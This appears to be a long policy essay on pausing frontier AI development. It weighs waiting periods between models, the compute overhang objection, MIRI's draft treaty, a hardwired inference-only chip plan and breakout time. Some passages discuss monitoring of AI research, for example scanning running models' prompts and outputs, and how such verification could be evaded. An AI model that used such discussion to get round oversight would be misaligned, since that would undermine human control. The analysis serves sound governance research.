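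No one has tested whether a long pause would hold. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks competition makes that unlikely without outside rules, because each week of holding back gives rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Anthropic once promised to pause if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios. The companies have since paused briefly anyway. None of these pauses depended on a rival stopping too, so they provide very little evidence about a joint one.

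### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei wants a slowdown much longer than six weeks. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he spoke up because AI has begun to help build its own successors and because the Hugging Face attack could have done far more damage with more capable agents. He wants outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement that includes China.

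He doesn't want a general halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then get ahead. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would support a pause that bound everyone, which would clarify whether he objects to pausing alone or has a main argument other than the one about China.

A second essay, published with the news of the delayed training run, contains a more specific proposal. After training a new model that advances its capabilities, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to help develop a more powerful successor. This experimental rule is meant to give researchers time to examine the model first. Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. According to La Nación, he compares the waiting period to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which absorb neutrons to keep a chain reaction from running away.

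To see how the delay builds up, suppose that the first model takes 120 days to develop and that each new model doubles the speed of research once researchers can use it. While a new model is waiting to be cleared, researchers keep using the best one already cleared.

| Waiting period | Second model finished | Fifth model finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 180 | Day 233 |
| 14 days | Day 187 | Day 261 |
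| 60 days | Day 210 | Day 330 |
| 90 days | Day 225 | Day 360 |

Without a waiting period, the fifth model comes about a week after the fourth, which leaves almost no time for testing. The 14-day rule delays the fifth model by four weeks and the 90-day rule by more than four months.

If AI research doesn't accelerate itself, the waiting period costs much less. Let s be the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the previous one. If the wait is w days and ends before the next model is finished, it sets that model back by

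w × (1 − 1/s)

days. When the new model is no better at research than the old one, s is 1 and the delay is zero. If it makes research 10% faster, Anthropic's rule costs 1.3 days per model, and the proposed law would cost five to eight. There would also be some paperwork, and researchers would have to do without a slightly better assistant for a while. The rule is therefore cheap where AI research is not accelerating itself, and slows development most where each model makes the next one arrive much sooner.

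OpenAI's account of its own research suggests that s may still be modest. By mid-August, its research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of agent time per workday of human labour, but people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company expects the work that is hardest to automate, and perhaps compute, to become the bottleneck. A better model can't remove those bottlenecks quickly, so keeping it out of research for two weeks may not matter much yet.

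Enforcing the rule by law would be difficult. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* contrasts a speed limit on self-improvement with the Cold War treaties that capped missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators with access to a company's internal systems could see the difference, but a law would also have to define what counts as a new model. Companies update their models constantly, and a company that wanted to avoid the wait could call each improvement a minor revision.

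### The overhang objection

A common objection to a long pause is that it stores up progress and then releases it all at once. The stored chips and ideas are called an overhang. The argument runs as follows:

1. The capability of a new model depends on how much compute its developer uses and how efficient its algorithms are.
2. A pause on training stops developers from building more capable models, but factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods.
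3. When the pause ends, developers can use all of those chips and methods in their first large training run.
4. Capabilities then jump past several stages that would otherwise have arrived one at a time, so safety researchers never get to study the systems in between, and everyone else has less time to adapt.

The size of the jump depends on how much training compute and algorithms advance during the pause. On the capability scale built by Ho, Denain and colleagues, the fivefold yearly growth in training compute accounts for roughly half of recent progress, and better algorithms account for the rest. If both kept advancing at their usual rates through a two-year pause, the first big training run afterwards could bring up to two years of normal progress at once. If only one did, the run could bring about one year's worth, and if neither did, there would be no jump.

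Even the full jump would only return AI to the level it would have reached without a pause, and nobody would have had the stronger systems for two years. Whether that is an improvement depends on what researchers can learn from the models they already have. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, which is a reason to think the time would be useful. But if the worst problems appear only in more capable models, developers would face several new ones at once after the pause.

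The pauses of 2026 were too short to test the objection. If compute grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year, effective compute grows by a factor of only about 1.4 in six weeks. The companies' rivals also kept training, so the frontier had no gap to make up. But OpenAI's data support one step of the argument. When the company restricted work on Astra, its researchers quickly found other uses for the chips, and some of what they learned on other models could presumably help a later version of Astra.

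AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found none. This is some evidence against the objection, because if interruptions commonly led to jumps, the search should have found one. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely those technologies resemble AI. A good comparison needs an interruption during which some essential input kept improving, and a measure of performance from before and after.

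One reader replied that many technologies lack an overhang because their progress depends mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may depend mainly on compute, which will get cheaper during a pause. Tall buildings illustrate the difference. The Empire State Building was the world's tallest from 1931 to 1970, and the tower that overtook it was only about 9% taller. Engineering had advanced a great deal by then, but for most of that time few people had wanted to pay for anything taller. AI developers clearly want larger models, so much of that demand would remain when a legal ban ended. The search is evidence against a jump, but I don't think it settles the question for AI.

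Supporters of a pause also answer that fewer chips would pile up than the objection assumes. If nobody may train a larger model, companies have less reason to buy chips, investors have less reason to fund research, and factories expand more slowly. If the growth of compute available for training fell from fivefold to twofold a year, then over two years the chips would add about five months of normal progress to the jump instead of nearly a year.

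Demand wouldn't collapse, though, because most AI compute already goes to running models, and people would keep finding uses for the existing ones. A data centre built for inference could switch at least partly to training when the pause ended. Companies may also keep buying chips to be ready if they know that a pause will end in two years, but they have less reason to if it has no fixed end.

### The jump under each ceiling

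If AI capabilities have a low ceiling, the jump can't go beyond it, however many chips accumulate during the pause. Suppose the ceiling is 10 points above the best current model on Epoch AI's index. That is about nine months of progress at the current rate, so a five-year pause couldn't produce a larger jump than a nine-month one. If the ceiling is also below the danger level, the jump only brings products that the pause delayed.

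A low ceiling above the danger level is harder to handle, because many developers may cross that level at nearly the same time. If algorithms keep becoming three times more efficient each year, a dangerous model needs only a ninth as much compute after a two-year pause. Both the leader and a smaller company with that much compute could then train one as soon as the pause ended. Without a pause, the smaller company would have reached the same point on the same date, but the leader would have had the capability first and could have used it to strengthen defences. The pause replaces that head start with two years in which nobody has the capability. Defenders benefit if they can use existing models to prepare, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they made security repairs during their pauses.

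If the ceiling is high, it doesn't usefully limit the jump, and the risk depends on whether chip production and research also stop. If both continue during a pause, developers could train a much stronger model when it ends, then use the accumulated chips to run huge numbers of copies as AI researchers. If research has become self-accelerating by then, the first jump could quickly lead to others. A waiting period would slow that sequence, but only after the first new model had appeared.

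At recent rates of progress, halting chip production during the pause would prevent roughly half of the progress that would otherwise build up. The other half comes from better algorithms, which are harder to stop because researchers can test many ideas on small models and use existing AI systems to help.

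## Designs for a pause lasting years and for keeping one possible

The halts of 2026 lasted days or weeks, and each company checked only itself. A pause of several years would have to keep working while algorithms improve and rivals have good reasons to cheat. Two groups of researchers have worked out how the United States and China might run one. A draft treaty from MIRI would cap training and restrict research, while a proposal led from Berkeley would replace the world's AI chips with ones that can't train new models.

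### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They don't expect governments to sign it soon and suggest reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states. Most other countries would join for the benefits or under pressure, including sanctions.

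The agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and inspectors monitor them. Smaller runs need no permission. Chips kept in one place must be in a monitored facility if their combined computing power exceeds that of 16 H100s.

At the estimated cost per operation of training Grok 4, a run of 10^24 operations costs about $1 million and a run of 10^22 about $10,000. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need 13 days for the smaller run and three and a half years for the larger one. A small laboratory could therefore keep training small models on its own machines, but would need years to complete a run close to the banned size.

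No law in force is nearly as strict. The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold, and it would stop anyone from training another DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 operations) or gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model (about 5 × 10^24). Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model, and they think a threshold that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

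To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the chips that already exist. Intelligence and police agencies would combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, inspections and whistleblower tips. Monitoring only new chips would be easier but would not be enough, even though they will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of chips that escape monitoring rather than their share of the total. If the world has the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, as Stanford HAI estimates, and inspectors find 99% of them, the other 171,000 could repeat Grok 4's training in two months, if somebody managed to bring them together.

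New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that only three firms produce high-bandwidth memory and think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today. In the worst case, governments could stop production. But enforcement gets harder when the rules have to catch smaller amounts of compute. In a post announcing the paper, *Is a pause enforceable? New paper out*, they suggest that every policy may have a breakdown point, a training run size below which it can't be enforced.

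### Restricting research

Better algorithms bring that breakdown point closer every year. If efficiency improves 3x a year, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five H100s after a year and to one after two and a half years to keep the same protection. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. The agreement therefore also restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or would undermine verification.

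Scher and colleagues also want to prevent sudden advances like the Transformer, which by one estimate reduced compute needs as much as about two years of ordinary progress would. They concede that the agreement would fail if a completely different approach that needs far less compute succeeded.

To last for decades, the agreement would need research restrictions that work very well. If a dangerous model takes as much compute as Grok 4 did, a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP lasts ten years only if efficiency improves by less than about 1.9x a year, and 20 years only if it improves by less than about 1.4x a year. Every central estimate of the current rate is higher. Unless the restrictions slowed progress enough, the Council would have to keep lowering the cap.

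Research is harder to check than chips because it can leave little physical trace. Scher and colleagues' plan relies partly on the fact that few people can advance the field, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

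Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 paper, describes checks that would also cover AI systems. These include training-data reviews and software that scans running models' prompts and outputs. But such checks work only on monitored chips, and running a model takes relatively few chips, so nearly all the relevant clusters would need monitoring.

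Inspectors could also work inside the companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a proposal to give American and Chinese inspectors read-only access to a company's messages, code and records of chip use. With this access, inspectors could probably enforce quite detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own. But each company would be opening its records to auditors from a rival country. Barnett adds that states may refuse to allow inspections of classified research, which would leave their rivals unsure whether they have a secret AI programme, even if they don't.

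### How long the agreement would last, and why it would start now

Scher and colleagues want the halt to continue until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. Their possible conditions for ending it include an alignment research field with a record of solving problems over several years, and broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

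Scher and colleagues grant that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt that it would be enough. Some AI companies hope that AI systems will soon do much of the alignment research, which would shorten the wait. Scher and colleagues consider this a gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and systems strong enough to solve it may not be trustworthy. They also doubt that better defences could replace a halt, since some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be far easier to carry out than to defend against.

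Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not wait until the danger is closer, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and a halt has to begin before anyone trains a model that has one. Barnett explains why the halt has to come before training. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control how people use computers as well as how they train models.

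This is a good argument for starting early, but it may already be late by the design's own standard. In 2025, Scher and colleagues considered existing models safe enough to run without supervision. Since then, OpenAI has rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and AI has begun to speed up AI research. If either ability counts as dangerous, the agreement would need controls on inference from its first day. Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid those controls because they are more invasive.

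### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a pause built into the chips themselves. Three of them explain it in a newspaper article, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English. The plan has four parts:

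1. Countries stop making chips that can train frontier models.
2. They find and register the existing chips and check that nobody uses them to train such models.
3. Factories make inference-only chips instead, which can run approved models but are of no practical use for training new ones.
4. As the inference-only chips arrive, countries phase out the old ones.

On an ordinary AI chip, a model's weights are data that the chip loads from memory, so the same chip can run many different models or train a new one. Holliday told Nautilus that training needs certain operations, which an inference-only chip would restrict. One way to make such a chip is to build the weights permanently into the circuits. *Hardwired*, an article about the Canadian company Taalas, describes one such chip, the HC1, which contains a small Llama model with 8 billion weights and can't run any other. Taalas claims the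 chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, while drawing about 200 watts. No independent tests had confirmed these figures when the article appeared. A model with a trillion weights would need roughly 125 of these chips.

Until the new chips are ready, governments would need another way to stop training. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use all of their compute for inference. It recommends this only until better rules allow training to resume, but the same requirement could apply until the new chips replace the old ones.

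Fithian thinks cheating on the necessary scale would be very hard to hide. Training Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, in a data centre larger than Central Park. Companies also leave a paper trail when they buy chips and write them off against tax. A country that wanted to make its own chips would need lithography machines from ASML, each of which takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship.

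Holliday speaks of "maybe 10 years", and the article says a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. A pause that long would require efficiency to improve slowly. Suppose training a model like Astra takes 100,000 chips half a year today. After ten years, training it in half a year would take about 1,700 chips if efficiency improved 1.5x a year, about 100 at 2x and only two at 3x. The article is mainly about the risk from models well beyond Astra, which would need more chips. Even so, at 3x a year it's hard to see how the pause could last ten years, since a few overlooked chips would be enough to train a model like Astra.

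Efficiency would probably improve more slowly under the plan, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The article suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for work that they declare openly. Everyone else would gradually lose the hardware for large experiments. Small experiments would remain possible on gaming chips, which can also train models, unless governments restrict those too. Unlike the MIRI agreement, the plan has no list of forbidden research, so it slows research less directly. It may be easier to enforce, though, because inspectors can find chips more easily than they can detect forbidden research.

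A pause that halts production of training-capable chips also deals better with the overhang, because the stock of those chips doesn't grow during the pause. But a government that regretted the pause would have to wait for factories to make such chips again.

### Keeping both sides in

Both plans require the United States and China to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint between two AI powers, finds that if the follower keeps racing, rules that slow the leader and make it less likely to cause a catastrophe can raise the worldwide risk of one.

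Eichengreen and colleagues don't assume that the two countries trust each other. A government that cheats might gain immediately, but it would lose the agreement's benefits if it were caught and the other side resumed training. Good monitoring therefore makes cheating less attractive. They admit that leaders may be too impatient for this to work, and that violations may become easier to hide as algorithms improve.

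*Agreements Have a Clock* estimates how long such cooperation could last. In its model, compute keeps growing while both sides obey the pause, so a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier in less time each year. Cooperation would hold for almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much as the model assumes, and would never start if it cost twice the assumed amount. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but even the longer period is well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. The hardwired pause stops the production of training-capable chips, so a secret project would gain less from waiting, at least in hardware.

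### Breakout time

If a country openly leaves the agreement and tries to build a dangerous system, the others have until it succeeds to persuade it, sanction it or stop it some other way. In nuclear arms control, breakout time is the time a country needs to make enough material for one bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran was meant to keep that time at a year or more.

*AI breakout time, a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to AI. It argues that AI models speed up work on their successors, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system will take less time than the fifth before it. A pause that begins closer to the danger level leaves less warning.

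Suppose five equal steps separate today's best model from a dangerous one. The first step takes a year, and each new model halves the time needed for the next step. A country that breaks a pause starting today needs 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 months, or almost two years, to reach the dangerous model. If the pause starts after four steps, the country needs about three weeks. If AI didn't speed up research at all, that last step would still take a year. These times are for a violator that works as fast as today's leading companies. One with fewer chips or researchers would take longer.

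The pause in Plan A would come very late. The two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The argument for waiting, as Dickens (2026) describes it in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, is that AI isn't catastrophically dangerous before that level and could then help with safety research. He disagrees and thinks a pause would be easier to achieve now. Breakout time is a reason to agree with him if the ceiling is high, because by 2035 in Plan A a violator could have the equivalent of a great many expert AI researchers.

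If the ceiling is low, however, Plan A's pause would stop very little, because AI at the level of top experts would already have nearly all the abilities it was ever going to have. No starting date is best for both a low and a high ceiling, since an early pause would leave more warning but would give up real improvements for nothing if the ceiling turned out to be below the danger level.

Breakout time also depends on the number of chips. The MIRI agreement keeps existing chips at monitored sites, each on some country's territory. If a government expelled the inspectors and seized 100,000 H100s, it could repeat Grok 4's training in a little over three months, which leaves very little time for sanctions to work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make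 them. Their agreement keeps the chips so that people can go on using AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

The hardwired pause would start with a similarly short breakout time, which would lengthen as the old chips disappeared. It wouldn't reach a decade, because the factories would still be running and could presumably go back to making training-capable chips. Meanwhile, better algorithms would keep shortening it, so the old chips would have to disappear quickly.

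### What the designs cost under a low ceiling

Both plans allow inference, so people would lose only the improvements that further training would have brought. Nobody knows how large that loss would be. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, reports finding no great analysis of the question.

Suppose AI at a low ceiling would provide 20% more value per year than today's models do. A ten-year halt to training would then lose as much value as today's AI provides in two years. Banning the use of AI as well would bring the total loss to 12 years' worth. Even two years' worth is an enormous loss if the pause turns out to have been unnecessary, and it would be larger if today's models are further below the ceiling.

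If AI abilities level off below superintelligence, restrictions on research may do more harm than the cap on training. The main improvements left would be models that are cheaper, more reliable and better suited to particular jobs. The MIRI agreement allows some narrow applications, but it would forbid a better general algorithm even if its inventor only wanted to make AI cheaper. Governments would also keep interviewing thousands of researchers to guard against a danger that didn't exist.

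Some opponents worry more about the inspectors' power than about the economic loss. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that a global pause probably can't achieve its aims, and cites Matthew Barnett's warning about a permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This is a serious answer if superintelligence is reachable, but if it isn't, nobody can gain that kind of control, and the surveillance doesn't prevent a greater tyranny. Scher and colleagues also point out that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear research, and they want narrow powers under multilateral control. Those limits would help whether or not superintelligence is reachable.

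Long pauses would also protect the companies that already have the best models. If AI capabilities have a low ceiling, rivals would normally catch up within a few years and force prices down, but a pause would stop them from training competing models. For this reason, Eichengreen and colleagues warn that the leading developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators prevent it. Inference-only chips could strengthen that monopoly, since whoever approves a model also decides whose product goes into the hardware. Open-weight models would limit how much the leaders could charge, if the authorities approved some of those too.

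If the low ceiling is above the danger level, the hardwired pause would limit the use of stolen and published models in a way that a training cap would not. A thief can run a dangerous model on any suitable ordinary chip, but not on a chip that runs only approved models, so large-scale use would become harder as the old chips disappeared. A small group could still use ordinary computers, though, and a flaw in an approved model might be hard to repair if its weights were part of the circuit.

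The hardwired pause might also suit a world with a low ceiling better than its purpose suggests. According to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*, analysts think chips built for one model suit large, predictable jobs that rely on stable models. When a better model comes out, the chip's owner is left with both an obsolete model and an obsolete chip. Eichengreen and colleagues expect a pause to make such chips more attractive, because frontier models would stop changing. A natural plateau would probably have the same effect, though this inference appears in neither source. Companies might then buy many of these chips without any treaty, and a government's requirement to use them would have been less of a burden than it feared. Even then, some customers would want chips that can run several models, and cheaper versions of the best models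 could keep appearing long after their abilities had stopped improving.

Governments would also have difficulty finding out that they were in this situation. None of the conditions that Scher and colleagues list for ending their halt covers the discovery that superintelligence was never possible. The scientific preserves could help, since researchers might test there, under supervision, whether larger models still bring new abilities. However, the largest tests would carry the risk that the pause was meant to avoid.

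### How governments could lose the option

A government that isn't ready for either plan can still try to keep a later pause possible. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes 15 ways to lose that option, sorts them into four groups, and judges how easily each could be reversed.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips or of new production | Ways to defeat chip monitoring |
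| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new methods and inference scaling | Distributed training; failed research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing AI that can keep itself running | | |
| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

These problems make each other worse. If governments lose track of chips, for example, better algorithms become more dangerous because people can run them on unmonitored hardware. Barnett also points out that there may be no clear sign of a point of no return, so governments could pass it without noticing. He therefore wants them to act early.

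He claims his recommendations would have "relatively small costs today". Governments would locate large stocks of chips and require new chips to report their location. They would also fund research into how to tell training from inference, require AI companies to report dangerous abilities, and start sharing information with China. Some of this could happen soon. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and what for, all of which could be in place within about a year.

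Barnett is probably right that most of these steps would impose little burden, at least compared with a halt, though he doesn't estimate the total. Reporting and research are cheap. But he also wants governments to restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent computing power instead. That would make chips much easier to locate, but it would leave universities and small companies dependent on a few cloud providers. Tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment would add to the lost sales and diplomatic trouble that chip controls already cause.

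A bigger limit of these steps is that four of the five losses Barnett calls almost impossible to reverse could still happen even if every government followed his advice. A register of chips doesn't stop researchers from improving algorithms or a company from training a dangerous model. The fifth loss, publishing such a model, might become less likely if governments heard about it in time. Preparation makes a later pause more likely to work, but it doesn't let a government wait indefinitely.

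### The Institute for Progress's test

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined their case in a report the following month. It found evidence that AI is rapidly taking over research tasks, but much less evidence of how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous that would be. It nevertheless recommended preparing, and set five criteria for any measure taken now:

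1. It should apply only to AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely.
4. It shouldn't put more cautious companies or countries at a systematic disadvantage.
5. It shouldn't create a regulatory system that somebody is likely to misuse.

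The third criterion is similar to robustness but not identical. AI could take over all AI research, and its capabilities could still level off at a low limit. In that case, a measure that is useful only if automated research is dangerous would meet neither standard.

One of the report's 23 recommendations is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main office for testing AI models, at least $84 million a year. That is about a sixth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. If AI plateaus at a dangerous level, the office's tests would help the government identify which models are dangerous. Most of the money would be wasted if AI proves harmless, but the sum is small enough that this hardly matters.

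The Institute also recommends that the government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre to develop ways of proving what its chips are doing. These methods could also help enforce export controls. The Institute wants the United States to use its talks with China to draw up guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare methods of verification. Talks cost very little, and neither plan for a long pause could begin without verification methods that both countries trust.

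The Institute has a much milder slowdown in mind than MIRI or the Berkeley researchers do. If automated research passed a danger threshold, companies would move people and chips from the riskiest projects to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that even this slowdown would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly.

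Some of the 23 recommendations meet the criteria more easily than others. Better defences against pandemics would be valuable even if AI research stopped tomorrow, because natural diseases would remain. Stricter chip controls are harder to justify, because if dangerous AI never arrives, they bring a clear benefit only if an American lead over China is worth having for its own sake. They could also make the talks with China harder. The report also calls for more electricity and data centres in the United States, which would be useful even if AI capabilities have a low ceiling but would mean many more chips to monitor during a later pause.
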